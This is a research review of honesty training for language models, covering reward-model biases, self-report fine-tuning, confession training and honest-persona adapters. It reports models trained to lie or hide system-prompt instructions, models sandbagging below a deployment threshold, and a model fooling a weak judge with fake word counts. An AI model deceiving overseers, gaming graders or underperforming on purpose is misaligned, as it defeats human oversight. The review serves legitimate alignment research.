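A strong preference for a feature is a mistake only when people don't share it. Reward models chose the answer with more list formatting 89.5% of the time, but miscalibration was lowest for this feature because people liked it about as much. Miscalibration was higher for jargon, which reward models chose 47.5% of the time and people chose only 20.9% of the time.

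Averaged across the five biases, the presence of the feature had a slight negative correlation with the human choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in their training data.

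There may be a simpler explanation for why the reward models chose jargon about half the time, which is that this is roughly what they learned from the training data. In ordinary answers, jargon often comes with real expertise, so people have little reason to reject it. Their dislike shows only when jargon is the main difference between two answers, so the reward models had few chances to learn it. An honesty dataset could have the same gap if its honest answers were also always well written.

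Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this by adding training pairs in which the bias counts against an answer. They took existing pairs where neither answer had the bias, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original answer as the preferred one. Training on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per bias, plus some ordinary examples for two of the biases, reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. The effect on miscalibration varied widely between biases.

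| Bias | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. Sycophancy, the bias closest to dishonesty, may have got worse. The biased answer always loses in the new pairs, so under the training formula each step lowers the weight on the bias, whether or not that weight was too high to begin with. This may explain the sycophancy result, because the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and the new pairs pushed them further in that direction.

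That may be no loss for honesty, because miscalibration measures disagreement with a human majority, and a majority that enjoys flattery is a poor guide to whether an answer is sincere. The chat models used as judges are more worrying because they preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about half for people. Developers who use such judges to label honesty data could add a preference for flattery to it.

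The new pairs also have a flaw that the test couldn't detect. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers, so a reward model could learn to give lower scores to GPT-4o's rewriting style. In the test pairs, GPT-4o had written both versions, so this penalty would apply to both and cancel out.

### Cues that could pass for honesty

None of this research trained a model on honesty pairs and then checked which cue it had learned instead of honesty. There is good evidence that models and people respond to certain cues, but those cues' role in honesty training is mostly conjecture.

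Expressed confidence is the cue with the strongest evidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier findings that reward models score the same answer higher when it states more confidence, and that they can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. The human raters who supply the labels have a similar bias, as they tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty and miss more factual errors in assertive text. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists hedging among the attributes that can drive a reward model's preference regardless of answer quality. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports quantified uncertainty as one of six suspicious patterns in 50 pairs scored by one reward model.

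General preference training therefore tends to reward confidence. Honesty pairs in which the bad example is a confident falsehood would push the model towards hedging instead. A model trained on both could end up with almost any tone, because neither kind of training teaches it to match its tone to its belief.

Length is harder to handle because it is tied to both confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from its reward for each token (a word or piece of a word). With the heaviest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right (AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and none of the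 other changes occurred without the penalty.

They attribute the result to the penalty, which discouraged hedging, and to the reward model, which scored confident answers higher anyway. They did not test that explanation directly, and the accuracy figure is imprecise, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.52. Still, the result is a reason for caution about cleaning up honesty data one cue at a time.

Lamparth and colleagues also analysed advice from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. Disagreeing politely seems to take an extra sentence or two, so in honesty data based on natural replies, the honest answer may be the longer one. Flattering falsehoods invented for a dataset are often padded, which makes the honest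 answer shorter instead.

Refusals and apologies are common in safety data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched the pairs in RewardBench 2, a newer test for reward models, for simple text patterns that predict the preferred answer. They report odds ratios, which are the odds that an answer with the pattern is preferred divided by the odds for an answer without it. In the safety pairs, the ratio was 25.5 for apologetic words and 161 for refusal phrases in reply to requests for personal information.

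Refusing is often the right answer to those requests, so the pattern is not a flaw in the safety data. It becomes a spurious cue if the model applies it to other questions, where "I'm sorry, I can't discuss that" avoids both lying and telling the truth. In the pairs about factual accuracy, only three patterns passed the statistical checks. All three were much weaker, and none was apology or refusal. Preferred answers more often had section headings, while rejected answers more often had words like "renowned" and a high share of common short words.

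These figures describe the data, and a trained model may ignore even a strong pattern in it. Ravuru and Srivastava studied a separate task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They edited patterns out of the text to see whether two trained classifiers changed their predictions. One pattern had an odds ratio of about 10, but neither classifier relied on it.

Style can also outweigh truth in a trained reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite results from RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. The top-ranked reward model chose the right answer 89.0% of the time when style favoured it and 46.6% of the time when style favoured the wrong answer, slightly worse than guessing.

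Disagreement is a less obvious cue. *SparseRM* (2025) examined which internal features of a Gemma model best separate good from bad answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One of the top ten features represented untrue remarks, but others represented joking and "negation or disagreement". True answers to these questions often have to contradict a popular belief, so a model could do well by learning to disagree, and it might then contradict users who are right.

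| Cue | Where researchers have measured it | Mistaken lesson it could teach in honesty training (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Reward models and human raters, who tend to penalise it | Add doubt to every claim, if the dishonest answers sound certain |
| Confidence | Reward models, which tend to reward it | Sound sure, if the honest answers are plain statements of fact |
| Length | Preference data, reward models and trained language models | Longer answers are franker, if the dishonest answers simply agree |
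| Refusal and apology | Preference data on safety | Decline whenever the truth is awkward |
| Disagreement | The internal features of one model | Contradict the user |

Reward models also respond to the style of particular language models, according to other research that Lamparth and colleagues cite, so authorship is another possible cue.

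## Where the dishonest answer comes from

The false answer in an honesty dataset can come from another author, from the model's own mistakes, or from a model asked to write a falsehood. Self-report fine-tuning (SRFT) allows a fairly clean comparison of these sources, because researchers can change the false answer while keeping the question, layout and confession the same. Two sets of experiments with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, seem to contradict each other. In the first, honesty transferred when the model confessed to "on-policy" falsehoods, but in the second, "off-policy" falsehoods worked much better.

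### Training a model to err and then admit it

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, introduced SRFT with a dataset of 385 high-school questions. They used GPT-4.1 to generate each question with a correct and an incorrect answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 to check them. Each question appears in two dialogues, for a total of 770. In one pair, the user asks for the term for cell death through injury or disease. In the first dialogue, the assistant correctly answers "necrosis", and when the user asks whether that was the truth, it says yes. In the second, it answers "apoptosis", which is programmed cell death, and then admits that it was not telling the truth.

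The researchers trained the model on both of the assistant's turns. The first turn teaches it to give false answers about half the time, and the second teaches it to report honestly on what it has just said. After training, its accuracy on 400 new questions of the same kind fell from 99% to 61%. When the researchers supplied the first answer themselves, the trained model correctly reported whether that answer was true or false 96% of the time.

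The confessions don't clearly distinguish lying from being wrong. In some, the assistant admits to not telling the truth, and in others it apologises for an error. The dialogues could therefore teach either accuracy or honesty, as could the pairs about Saturn and Jupiter.

To test transfer, Li and colleagues gave the model four tasks of 20 to 150 turns each. The system prompt contained a hidden instruction and an order to keep it secret. In control runs, the model had only the ordinary task. After each run, the model had to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and one that it had none.

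They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of hidden instructions that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct. The score ranges from 0, for a model that admits no hidden instructions, to 1, for a model that admits them all and never invents one. GPT-4.1 scored 0 before SRFT and 0.98 after it. A fixed series of follow-up questions then recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden instruction, depending on the task, compared with none before training. The training data contained no hidden goals or orders to keep secrets, so what the model learned from school questions generalized to a very different situation.

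On a second question with similar wording, the trained model scored 0.96, but it claimed a secret objective that it did not have in about 11% of the control trials on two of the tasks. Questions about whether it was doing harm scored much lower, at 0.32 and 0.55, partly because some of the hidden instructions were not obviously harmful.

Some of what the model learned was just a phrase. Li and colleagues print three randomly chosen interrogations from one task, and in all three the model answers a question about further details with a stock confession from its training data, "Yes, my last reply was accurate," which doesn't fit the question.

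SRFT also had no significant effect on how often the model carried out its hidden instructions. It changed only what the model said about them when asked.

### Taking the recipe apart

Li and colleagues then retrained the model several times, changing one part of the data each time. They questioned every version about the same task records, all produced by untrained GPT-4.1, so that differences between records could not affect the comparison. Under these conditions, the model trained on the full recipe recovered 15%, 90%, 50% and 18% of the details in the four tasks.

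In one version, the false answers stayed in the dialogues but the model trained only on the confessions. This was not enough to make it reveal details in any of the four tasks, and its detection scores fell sharply in two of them.

A likely reason is that SFT teaches a model only the traits that are stronger in the examples than in its own responses. Untrained GPT-4.1 already recognised the false answers 98% of the time, so the confessions taught it almost nothing new and there was hardly any dishonesty to correct. Training on the false answers creates some dishonesty. When Li and colleagues trained the model on the first turn alone, the accuracy of its reports fell to about 73%. In the full recipe, the confessions would have to counteract that effect, which would mean larger changes to the weights. Li and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation and did not measure the changes directly.

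If this explanation is right, the model may not need to train on the false answer, as long as something else makes it likely to answer falsely. Li and colleagues went back to training only on confessions, but in the dialogues with false answers they added a system prompt telling the model to answer falsely. This partly restored the transfer.

Another experiment separated belief from truth, which the Saturn and Jupiter pairs could not do. It used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. The model apparently believes these repeated wrong answers. In one dataset, its confessions matched the truth, so it vouched for the correct answer and disowned its usual mistake. In the other, its confessions matched its belief, so it did the reverse.

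Most of the transfer disappeared when the confessions matched the truth, and much of it, though not all, came back when they matched the model's belief. This is good evidence that SRFT teaches something closer to honesty than to accuracy. The experiment has also now tested labelling a model's sincere but false answers as honest, which helped. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the dataset whose confessions matched the truth trained the model to lie in every report.

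Mixing an equal amount of ordinary instruction data into the training set did no harm, and the model even revealed more details. But reversing a random 10% of the confessions, only 77 dialogues, noticeably reduced the transfer.

System prompts during training had large effects in opposite directions. One prompt told the model to admit its factual mistakes when asked, which the dialogues already showed it doing. With this prompt, the share of details recovered fell from 55% to zero in one task and from 28% to zero in another. Li and colleagues suggest that the model generalises less when a prompt already produces the behaviour. However, a prompt describing an assistant who values honesty above everything raised the same figures to 88% and 63%. The effects may differ because the first prompt makes the confessions look like obedience to a narrow rule, while the second makes them look like part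 of a character.

### The side effects of learning to answer falsely

The trained model did not answer falsely on every task. Li and colleagues found no significant loss in performance on three difficult tests of science, mathematics and expert knowledge when the prompt told the model to reason step by step. Without that instruction, it often gave short answers like those in its training data and did worse.

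GPT-4.1 also became more likely to ignore its system prompt after SRFT. In 247 cases where the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, it followed the system prompt 72% of the time before SRFT and 61% after. The false answers caused the drop, since the rate was 78% after training on confessions alone and 29% after training on false answers alone.

This is a problem for the main result because the order to keep the hidden instruction secret was also in the system prompt. A model that follows its system prompt less closely will reveal more, whether or not it has become more honest. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but wasn't the main cause. That seems reasonable, because a drop of 11 percentage points in obedience is small next to a change from almost never confessing to almost always confessing. Still, they recommend tests in which an honest answer doesn't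 require the model to disobey anyone.

They also tried leaving the working model unchanged and using the SRFT version only for the interrogation. This second model received the record of the task and answered as if it had done the work itself. Detection fell only from 0.98 to 0.90, but in one task the share of details recovered fell from 55% to 15%. In a harder version of the tests, the system prompt also supplied an innocent cover story for the model to use if it accidentally revealed something. The ordinary SRFT model had resisted this in three of the four tasks, but the separate interrogation model did not resist it reliably. This arrangement spares users the false answers, but it is closer to a lie detector than to an honest model, because one model reports what another did.

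### Using the model's own mistakes

In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid teaching a model new mistakes by having it confess to ones it already makes. One might also expect real mistakes to teach honesty at least as well as invented ones.

GPT-4.1 answered each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, ten times. The dialogues used only the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time, because these provided both correct and incorrect answers. One set of dialogues used a wrong option the model had never chosen in its ten attempts, and another used a wrong answer it had given. The questions, layout and phrasing were the same in both.

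The first transfer test used 100 new questions from the same source. For each question, the researchers supplied a correct or incorrect answer as if the model had given it, with a system prompt instructing the model to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. They then asked the model whether the answer was truthful. The score was the rate of confession after incorrect answers minus the rate after correct ones, so a model that always confessed would score zero.

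The model trained on answers it never gives scored 48 points, while the one trained on its own mistakes scored 5, about the same as the untrained model. Without the system prompt, all three readily confessed. Under a milder prompt to defend the answer, both trained models still confessed, but the untrained one did not. The two kinds of training therefore differed only under strong pressure. The gap was even wider on two of the hidden-instruction tasks from the original study, where the model trained on answers it never gives came close to the maximum detection score and was the only one that reliably revealed what the instruction was.

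But that model also learned the habit the researchers were trying to prevent. They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using only those GPT-4.1 had answered correctly.

| Model | Wrong answers on questions GPT-4.1 had answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4.1 | 9% |
| Trained on its own mistakes | 11% |
| Trained on wrong answers it never gives | 48% |
| Original SRFT model | 43% |

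The post's introduction gives the untrained model's error rate as "essentially 0%", but its results section gives 9%. Both could be true. The error rate is zero by definition on the attempts used to select the questions, but a model that answers with some randomness will get a few of them wrong when asked again. If 9% is the error rate on a second attempt, it is the right baseline, and training the model on its own mistakes lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

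The 48% is close to the half of first answers that were false in training, so the model's habit of answering falsely seems to have transferred almost fully to a new set of questions. That fits less well with the original study, which found little damage on its three difficult tests. The format may explain the difference. SimpleQA, like the SRFT dialogues, has short questions that call for short answers, whereas the difficult tests called for worked solutions or explanations.

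The transfer and accuracy results may come from different models, which weakens the comparison between them. Chaurasia and colleagues trained one family of models that saw the multiple-choice options and another that answered freely. They used the second family for the accuracy test because it suited the format, which suggests that at least some of the transfer results came from the first. However, the original study found the same tradeoff. Training on confessions alone left the model 95% accurate on new school questions but unable to reveal any details, while the model trained with the full recipe revealed much more but was only 61% accurate. So far, every version of SRFT that transferred well and was tested for accuracy has also made the model give false answers to simple questions.

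### Two explanations that failed

Chaurasia and colleagues expected the problem to be that the model believed its own mistakes, so confessing to them would teach it to disown a belief rather than admit a falsehood.

They tested this by building two more datasets from the model's own mistakes, matched for question difficulty. They measured belief by how often the model gave an answer when asked repeatedly. The mistakes had an average belief of 0.13 in one dataset and 0.65 in the other. The models trained on these two datasets got nearly identical detection scores on the hidden-instruction tasks, whereas the weakly held mistakes should have transferred better if belief were the obstacle. Both models scored far below the one trained on answers it never gives.

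Both trained models rejected 89% of the wrong answers that came from elsewhere. They differed on wrong answers of the kind they would give themselves, of which the model trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% and the other model rejected 27%. The model trained on its own mistakes had therefore probably not just learned to say "no" whenever someone asked about an answer of its own, since it would then have rejected its own wrong answers but not those from elsewhere.

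The second model was therefore more willing to stand by its own errors, and it was also the one whose honesty transferred. Standing by a sincere mistake is honest, so a low rate of rejection here may be a good sign. Chaurasia and colleagues similarly suggest, tentatively, that the habit of reporting in line with one's beliefs transfers, rather than the act of confessing.

They also think this interpretation is consistent with the belief-strength test. That claim is harder to accept, because disowning an answer that the model gives 65% of the time should conflict with its beliefs more than disowning one that it gives 13% of the time, yet the results were the same.

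### Two meanings of "on-policy"

The two studies seem to conflict mostly because they use the same terms differently. Li and colleagues call a falsehood on-policy if the model has learned to give it by the end of training, and off-policy if it merely appears in the dialogue before the confession. Chaurasia and colleagues call a falsehood on-policy if the untrained model already gives it as a sincere mistake, and off-policy if the model never does.

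The false answers in the original recipe are therefore on-policy in the first sense and off-policy in the second. Before training, GPT-4.1 was 99% accurate on such questions and would rarely have given these false answers, but it gave many of them afterwards. The successful version in the second study is essentially the same recipe with different questions.

| Training data | The study's own term | Does the model learn to state something it disbelieves? | Does the confession match its belief? | Transfer |
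|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: full recipe | On-policy | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Same study: confessions only | Off-policy | No | Yes | Mostly lost |
| Same study: confessions only, with a prompt ordering false answers | More on-policy | Not from training, but the prompt demands it | Yes | Partly restored |
| Same study: hard questions, confessions follow belief | None | Yes | Yes | Largely restored |
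| Same study: hard questions, confessions follow truth | None | Yes | No | Mostly lost |
| Chaurasia and colleagues: wrong answers the model never gives | Off-policy | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Same study: the model's own mistakes | On-policy | Not clearly | Often not | Weak |

Who wrote the false text seems to matter much less than either term suggests. In the original study, GPT-4.1 itself apparently wrote the false answers on request. In the second study, they came from the answer options of a published test. Both kinds transferred well, and both were too short to carry much of anyone's style.

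### Must the model know that it is lying?

Most of the table fits the rule that the model has to learn to say something it disbelieves and then admit that it disbelieves it. The statement itself doesn't have to be false. On the hard questions, the answer the model disbelieved was the correct one, but the first turn was still a lie because the model disbelieved what it said, and the second was an honest confession because it reported that disbelief.

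The rule fits the failure of training on the model's own mistakes, since confessing to a sincere error involves no lie. It also fits the failure of training on confessions alone, since the model never learns to tell the lie. The prompt that ordered false answers is an intermediate case, and its result also fell in between.

The belief-strength test is the main evidence against the rule. If the rule held, mistakes with a belief of 0.13 would be closer to lies than mistakes with a belief of 0.65, and so should have transferred better.

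One possible explanation depends on what those numbers measure. In the main experiment, the model got every question right at least 40% of the time, so no wrong answer could have a belief above 0.6. An average of 0.65 must therefore come from other, harder questions or from a different measure. If the questions were harder, the matching for difficulty implies that the model was also usually wrong in the dataset with weak beliefs, but that its wrong answers varied more. An answer it gave 13% of the time would then be one of several guesses, and guessing is no more a lie than giving a wrong answer it firmly believes. The model might need to disbelieve an answer almost completely before confessing to it teaches the model anything.

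This explanation is speculative, and it came after the result. Chaurasia and colleagues describe the test as exploratory, with a small sample and only one evaluation, so it is weak evidence either way. They also point out that an answer from outside has a belief of almost zero by construction, so their experiments cannot fully separate the effect of disbelief from the effect of an outside source. The original study's false answers help a little to separate the two, because GPT-4.1 seems to have written them itself without believing them.

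Following the rule also doesn't guarantee transfer. When the system prompt told the model to admit factual mistakes, the dialogues still contained a lie followed by an honest confession, but the transfer disappeared in two tasks. Training on such dialogues can apparently teach a model to confess as a response to the prompt's instruction.

Two less favorable explanations could account for some of the pattern. First, unfamiliar false answers may change the weights more, and any large change may make the model more likely to reveal secrets. But on the hard questions, confessions that followed true answers must also have been unexpected for the model, since they contradicted what it believed, and they mostly failed to transfer. Second, learning to answer falsely may make the model disregard its system prompt, which required secrecy in both studies. However, the two datasets in the hard-question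 experiment contained the same first answers and differed only in the confessions, which counts against this being the whole explanation.

All of these results come from one model, GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues used a single random seed, and Chaurasia and colleagues mostly did the same, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance in a particular training run. The studies also share two researchers. Because GPT-4.1 is closed, neither team could examine its internals for signs of disbelief.

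In a useful next experiment, researchers would ask an open-weights model to write a deliberate falsehood for each question, then compare those answers with its sincere mistakes on the same questions. The same model would write both kinds of answer, and a probe could check whether it represents the deliberate falsehoods as false while writing them.

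## Training in situations where the model would have lied

Teaching a model to answer falsely so that it can confess also makes it give false answers to simple questions it used to answer correctly. It may be less harmful to use lies the model already tells when a prompt or its earlier training pushes it to. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, compared three self-report studies from late 2025: the one by Li and colleagues, one from Marks's own group and one from OpenAI. Marks concluded that self-report training can make models more honest in unfamiliar situations, but only if they would otherwise have been dishonest in the training situations.

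### Elephants and mice

Marks gives the example of a dataset that pairs simple questions, such as whether mice or elephants are larger, with answers such as "Elephants." A model that already gives these answers has no dishonesty for the training to correct, so it learns nothing about honesty that could carry over to other situations.

The SFT loss leads to the same conclusion. Suppose only two answers are possible and the model gives the honest one with probability p. The loss is −log p, and it pushes the two answers' scores apart with strength 1 − p. If the model answers "Elephants" 99% of the time, the push is 0.01. If a system prompt tells the model to lie and the model gives the honest answer only 20% of the time, the push is 0.8, or 80 times as strong.

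The argument doesn't fully apply to preference training. DPO compares the model with its own starting point, so every pair begins with the same factor, σ(0) = 0.5, however unlikely the lie was. Training on "Elephants" against "Mice" would therefore change the weights even of a model that never says "Mice". It's unclear whether this would make the model more honest elsewhere, because the two answers differ in truth as much as in honesty. Marks's three studies don't show whether it would, since they used fine-tuning on example responses or reinforcement learning.

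Marks also had some direct evidence from an early result by Li and colleagues, in which training on the confessions alone had almost no effect. Their published results were similar but less extreme.

Marks's condition is close to the rule that fits most of the SRFT results, which is that the model has to say something it disbelieves and then admit it. But the condition doesn't require training the model to lie, since a prompt that tempts it to lie is enough.

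### Lies the model already tells

Wang and colleagues tested this approach in a November 2025 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. They used 32 "model organisms" (models that researchers set up to be dishonest in a known way) across five settings. In three settings, earlier training had taught the models to lie, for instance about one specific fact. In the other two, the pressure to lie apparently came from the prompt. Wang and colleagues then trained the models on honesty data unrelated to these lies and checked whether they lied less.

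The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%. This is good evidence of transfer, because the training never mentioned the facts the models were hiding. But the models were still not honest in almost half of the cases.

In the self-report data, the model being trained wrote the first answer in each dialogue, and Wang and colleagues trained it only on the honest report that followed. The model therefore didn't practise giving false answers, whereas GPT-4.1 did in the original SRFT recipe.

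In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) adapted the data for their own experiments and described two formats. In the one-turn format, a system prompt encourages deception and the assistant answers honestly anyway. In the two-turn format, the assistant behaves deceptively in one turn and confesses in the next. In both, they trained only on the honest responses.

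Both formats put the model in situations where it might well have lied, as Marks's condition requires. The one-turn format also contains an obvious spurious cue, because every honest answer in it disobeys the system prompt. A model could learn to ignore system prompts and so look more honest whenever a prompt asks it to lie. Ignoring system prompts would not help much against lies that come from earlier training, so the three settings with such lies are the more informative part of the test.

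The best average honesty rate was 65%, but summaries of the work differ on how the researchers reached it. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a curator's short note, attributes the whole rise from 27% to 65% to fine-tuning on generic honesty data. A more detailed summary attributes the rise to 52% to fine-tuning and the rest to adding certain prompts. The second account better fits Marks's figures. If it is right, the gap between 52% and 65% is not evidence that one honesty dataset is better than another.

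Accounts also differ about which data produced the 52%. Marks attributes it to self-reports, whereas the detailed summary describes honest answers to prompts that encourage deception. These are roughly the two formats that Casademunt and colleagues adapted. The difference matters when choosing between them because only the second, one-turn format teaches the model to answer honestly the first time.

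One of the files that the Anthropic researchers first shared as honesty data contained only dishonest responses. They replaced it after another researcher noticed, and said they didn't believe they had used the wrong file in their own experiments. Anyone who trained a model on that file would have used dishonest responses instead of honest ones, and could not have detected the mistake from the file's format alone.

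Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge whether their own statements were truthful. These judgments distinguished lies from honest statements with an AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 when an honesty-trained model was the judge. The dishonest models therefore still had much of the information they were withholding, and honesty training only had to make them more likely to state facts they already had.

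### A separate place for honest answers

Self-report training might work by correcting lies. Marks describes another possibility, in which the model has a special kind of output where training never rewards dishonesty. The model would treat this output differently from its ordinary replies, so a habit of lying to users would not spread to it. Marks compares this to the chain of thought, where models sometimes openly plan to cheat and then hide the cheating in the reply, probably because developers train the two kinds of text differently.

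This output would need to reflect all of the ordinary assistant's knowledge but not its inclination to lie. That is difficult to train because the same weights produce both this output and the assistant's ordinary responses.

Wang and colleagues tried several versions of a method in which the model writes a marked block of text and is trained only for honesty there. In one, the model wrote the block in a style unlike its usual assistant style. In another, they trained the model to lie in its assistant replies but answer the same questions truthfully in the block, so that it would have to learn the difference between the two.

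None of these versions did better than training the ordinary assistant to be more honest and then asking it to use the block, a format it had not been trained on. The block also contained false answers about the same information that the assistant had learned to hide. Marks still expects the idea to work eventually, but no longer expects it to be easy.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used a firmer separation by training an "honest persona" into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The adapter is off while the main model writes its response, then switches on so that the honest persona can review the response and flag any misbehaviour. On a benchmark from Anthropic, the honest persona detected more than 95% of cases in which a model exploited the known biases of a reward model, even though that model had also been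 trained to conceal this.

*Ablating Split Personality Training*, later work by a member of that team, tested which parts of the method were necessary. The researcher trained adapters for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 2,800 examples covering 13 topics. Some adapters learned to respond to a special marker that introduced the honest persona, and others to an ordinary follow-up question from the user asking whether the last response had exploited any biases.

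The follow-up question worked at least as well as the separate persona. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, it reached 95.2% accuracy after one and a half passes through the data, whereas the persona format took four passes to reach 92.9%. On the Anthropic benchmark, both trained models scored above 92% with all six prompts tried, including prompts in the other model's format, while Llama without this training scored between 55% and 77%.

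Another comparison casts doubt on whether the method reveals hidden knowledge. The researcher trained the same adapter on a clean copy of Llama that had never learned to exploit a reward model, and it did equally well despite having no such knowledge to reveal. For example, when one response padded a definition with population statistics, both versions flagged the padding in their reviews. The model that had learned to exploit the reward model attributed the padding to a supposed Oxford study of reward-model biases, while the clean model called it irrelevant. The adapter therefore seems to have learned mainly to recognise bad responses from their text, which doesn't require hidden knowledge.

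The clean model also complicates Marks's condition. It had not been trained to conceal anything, yet honesty training still improved its reports considerably. But it got better at spotting a fault, which a model can do without becoming more honest. High detection scores could reflect either better detection or greater honesty unless the test includes something that only the model knows.

A switchable adapter may still have uses. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that a related technique, introspection adapters, trains a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning, and that it also works on models that developers fine-tuned in very different ways. For training honesty, though, the simplest format has so far worked as well as the elaborate ones.

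### OpenAI's confessions

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a method that also uses a separate output. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession, a report on whether the answer did what it should have. Another model scores the confession, and that score does not affect the reward for the original answer.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare confession training to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds. They expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, training will favour the trick. But once the model has used the trick, describing it is easy, and so is checking the description.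 Even if a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

The judge needs no answer key, so OpenAI could add confessions to its ordinary reinforcement learning environments instead of building special honesty tests. Barak and colleagues consider this a strength, because the model can't learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests. But Marks has doubts because nobody had chosen those environments for their tendency to make a model lie in its confession.

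GPT-5-Thinking, the model in the study, already confessed fairly well before the training and somewhat better after it. Marks questioned whether the improvement had anything to do with honesty. The evaluations tempted the model to misbehave in its main answer, but they did not clearly put pressure on it to hide the misbehavior afterwards. When the OpenAI researchers examined the trained model's faulty confessions, they found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions. Marks asked for the same analysis of the untrained model, and the researchers again found no deliberate omissions.

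That result favours Marks, because training can't remove lies that the model wasn't telling. The usual arithmetic of reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect some other improvement instead. The model writes several responses y, each with a reward R(y), and the training step for each is proportional to

(R(y) − mean R) ∇log π(y)

so responses with above-average rewards become more likely. If all the confessions are honest, honesty cannot explain why some of them score higher, and training has nothing to strengthen it with. Thoroughness still varies, and so do length and the number of requirements that the confession checks. These are what the model will learn.

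Marks at first suspected that the model had only adapted to the judge's idea of a good confession. The OpenAI researchers replied that the judge had different instructions in the evaluations than in training. In training, it scored the report's general accuracy. In the evaluations, it answered a specific question, such as whether the report admitted to getting problems wrong on purpose, and the researchers counted only cases in which the model had done so. Nearly all the evaluation situations were also unlike those in training. Marks accepted the correction and concluded that greater thoroughness was the most likely explanation.

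One of the OpenAI researchers then raised a problem with their own side's argument. The training judge tended to prefer longer confessions, and a longer confession contains more sentences that another judge could read as an admission. If the model had simply become wordier, it should also have admitted more often to things it hadn't done, and on some evaluations it did so slightly more often. The researcher thought thoroughness might well be the explanation but wouldn't rule out a real gain in honesty.

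Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. They sorted the confessions into five categories, from a clear statement that the bad behaviour had made the model fail an objective to an explicit denial that the behaviour had happened. When the model had misbehaved, training mainly led it to give the clear statement more often and say it was unsure less often. Little changed when it had not misbehaved, which makes it less likely that the model simply learned to confess more often. This is a useful improvement, but it may not reflect greater honesty. A model that says it is unsure may already be honest, so better judgment explains the change at least as well.

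In one evaluation, however, the model's confessions met the standard less often after training. The evaluation tested sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, by telling the model that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay under the limit. The motive is the hardest part for an outside reader to see, so leaving it out is a more serious failure than "borderline" suggests. The confession still may not be a lie, because the model may not have connected its answers to the limit when it looked back at them.

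The OpenAI researchers' strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the model learned to deceive a judge. They asked the model for texts with an exact number of words in each sentence and used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the real count was. The judge caught about half of the failures at first, and fewer as this trick spread. The same weak judge also scored the confessions, yet the rate at which the model admitted missing the word count rose to nearly 100%.

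Here the ordinary answers became misleading without anyone intending it, which fairly imitates how dishonesty could arise in real training. The OpenAI researchers argued that many production environments are like this. Marks agreed that correcting such cases would be valuable but questioned whether the confessions would have become less honest without the confession training. In unpublished experiments on a similar coding task, Marks saw signs that models learning to exploit a grader may even get better at recognising the exploit when asked.

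A comparison run with the same word-count training but no confession training would settle the point. One OpenAI researcher predicted that confession accuracy would stay flat in such a run, while Marks weakly expected it to rise. Nobody had run it at the time of the exchange, because it was technically awkward. The existing experiment shows something narrower but still encouraging: training with a judge weak enough for the model to fool in its main answers did not teach the model to lie in its confessions.

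To test honesty in Marks's sense, researchers would need an evaluation in which the untrained model lies in its confession. The OpenAI researchers were more interested in scaling up the method than in creating such lies, and they disputed that separate honest outputs haven't worked. Marks proposed a check that requires no lies, in which the model would confess in an ordinary reply to a user's follow-up question instead of in a separate output. If it did equally well, the separate output would be unnecessary, as it was in split-personality training.

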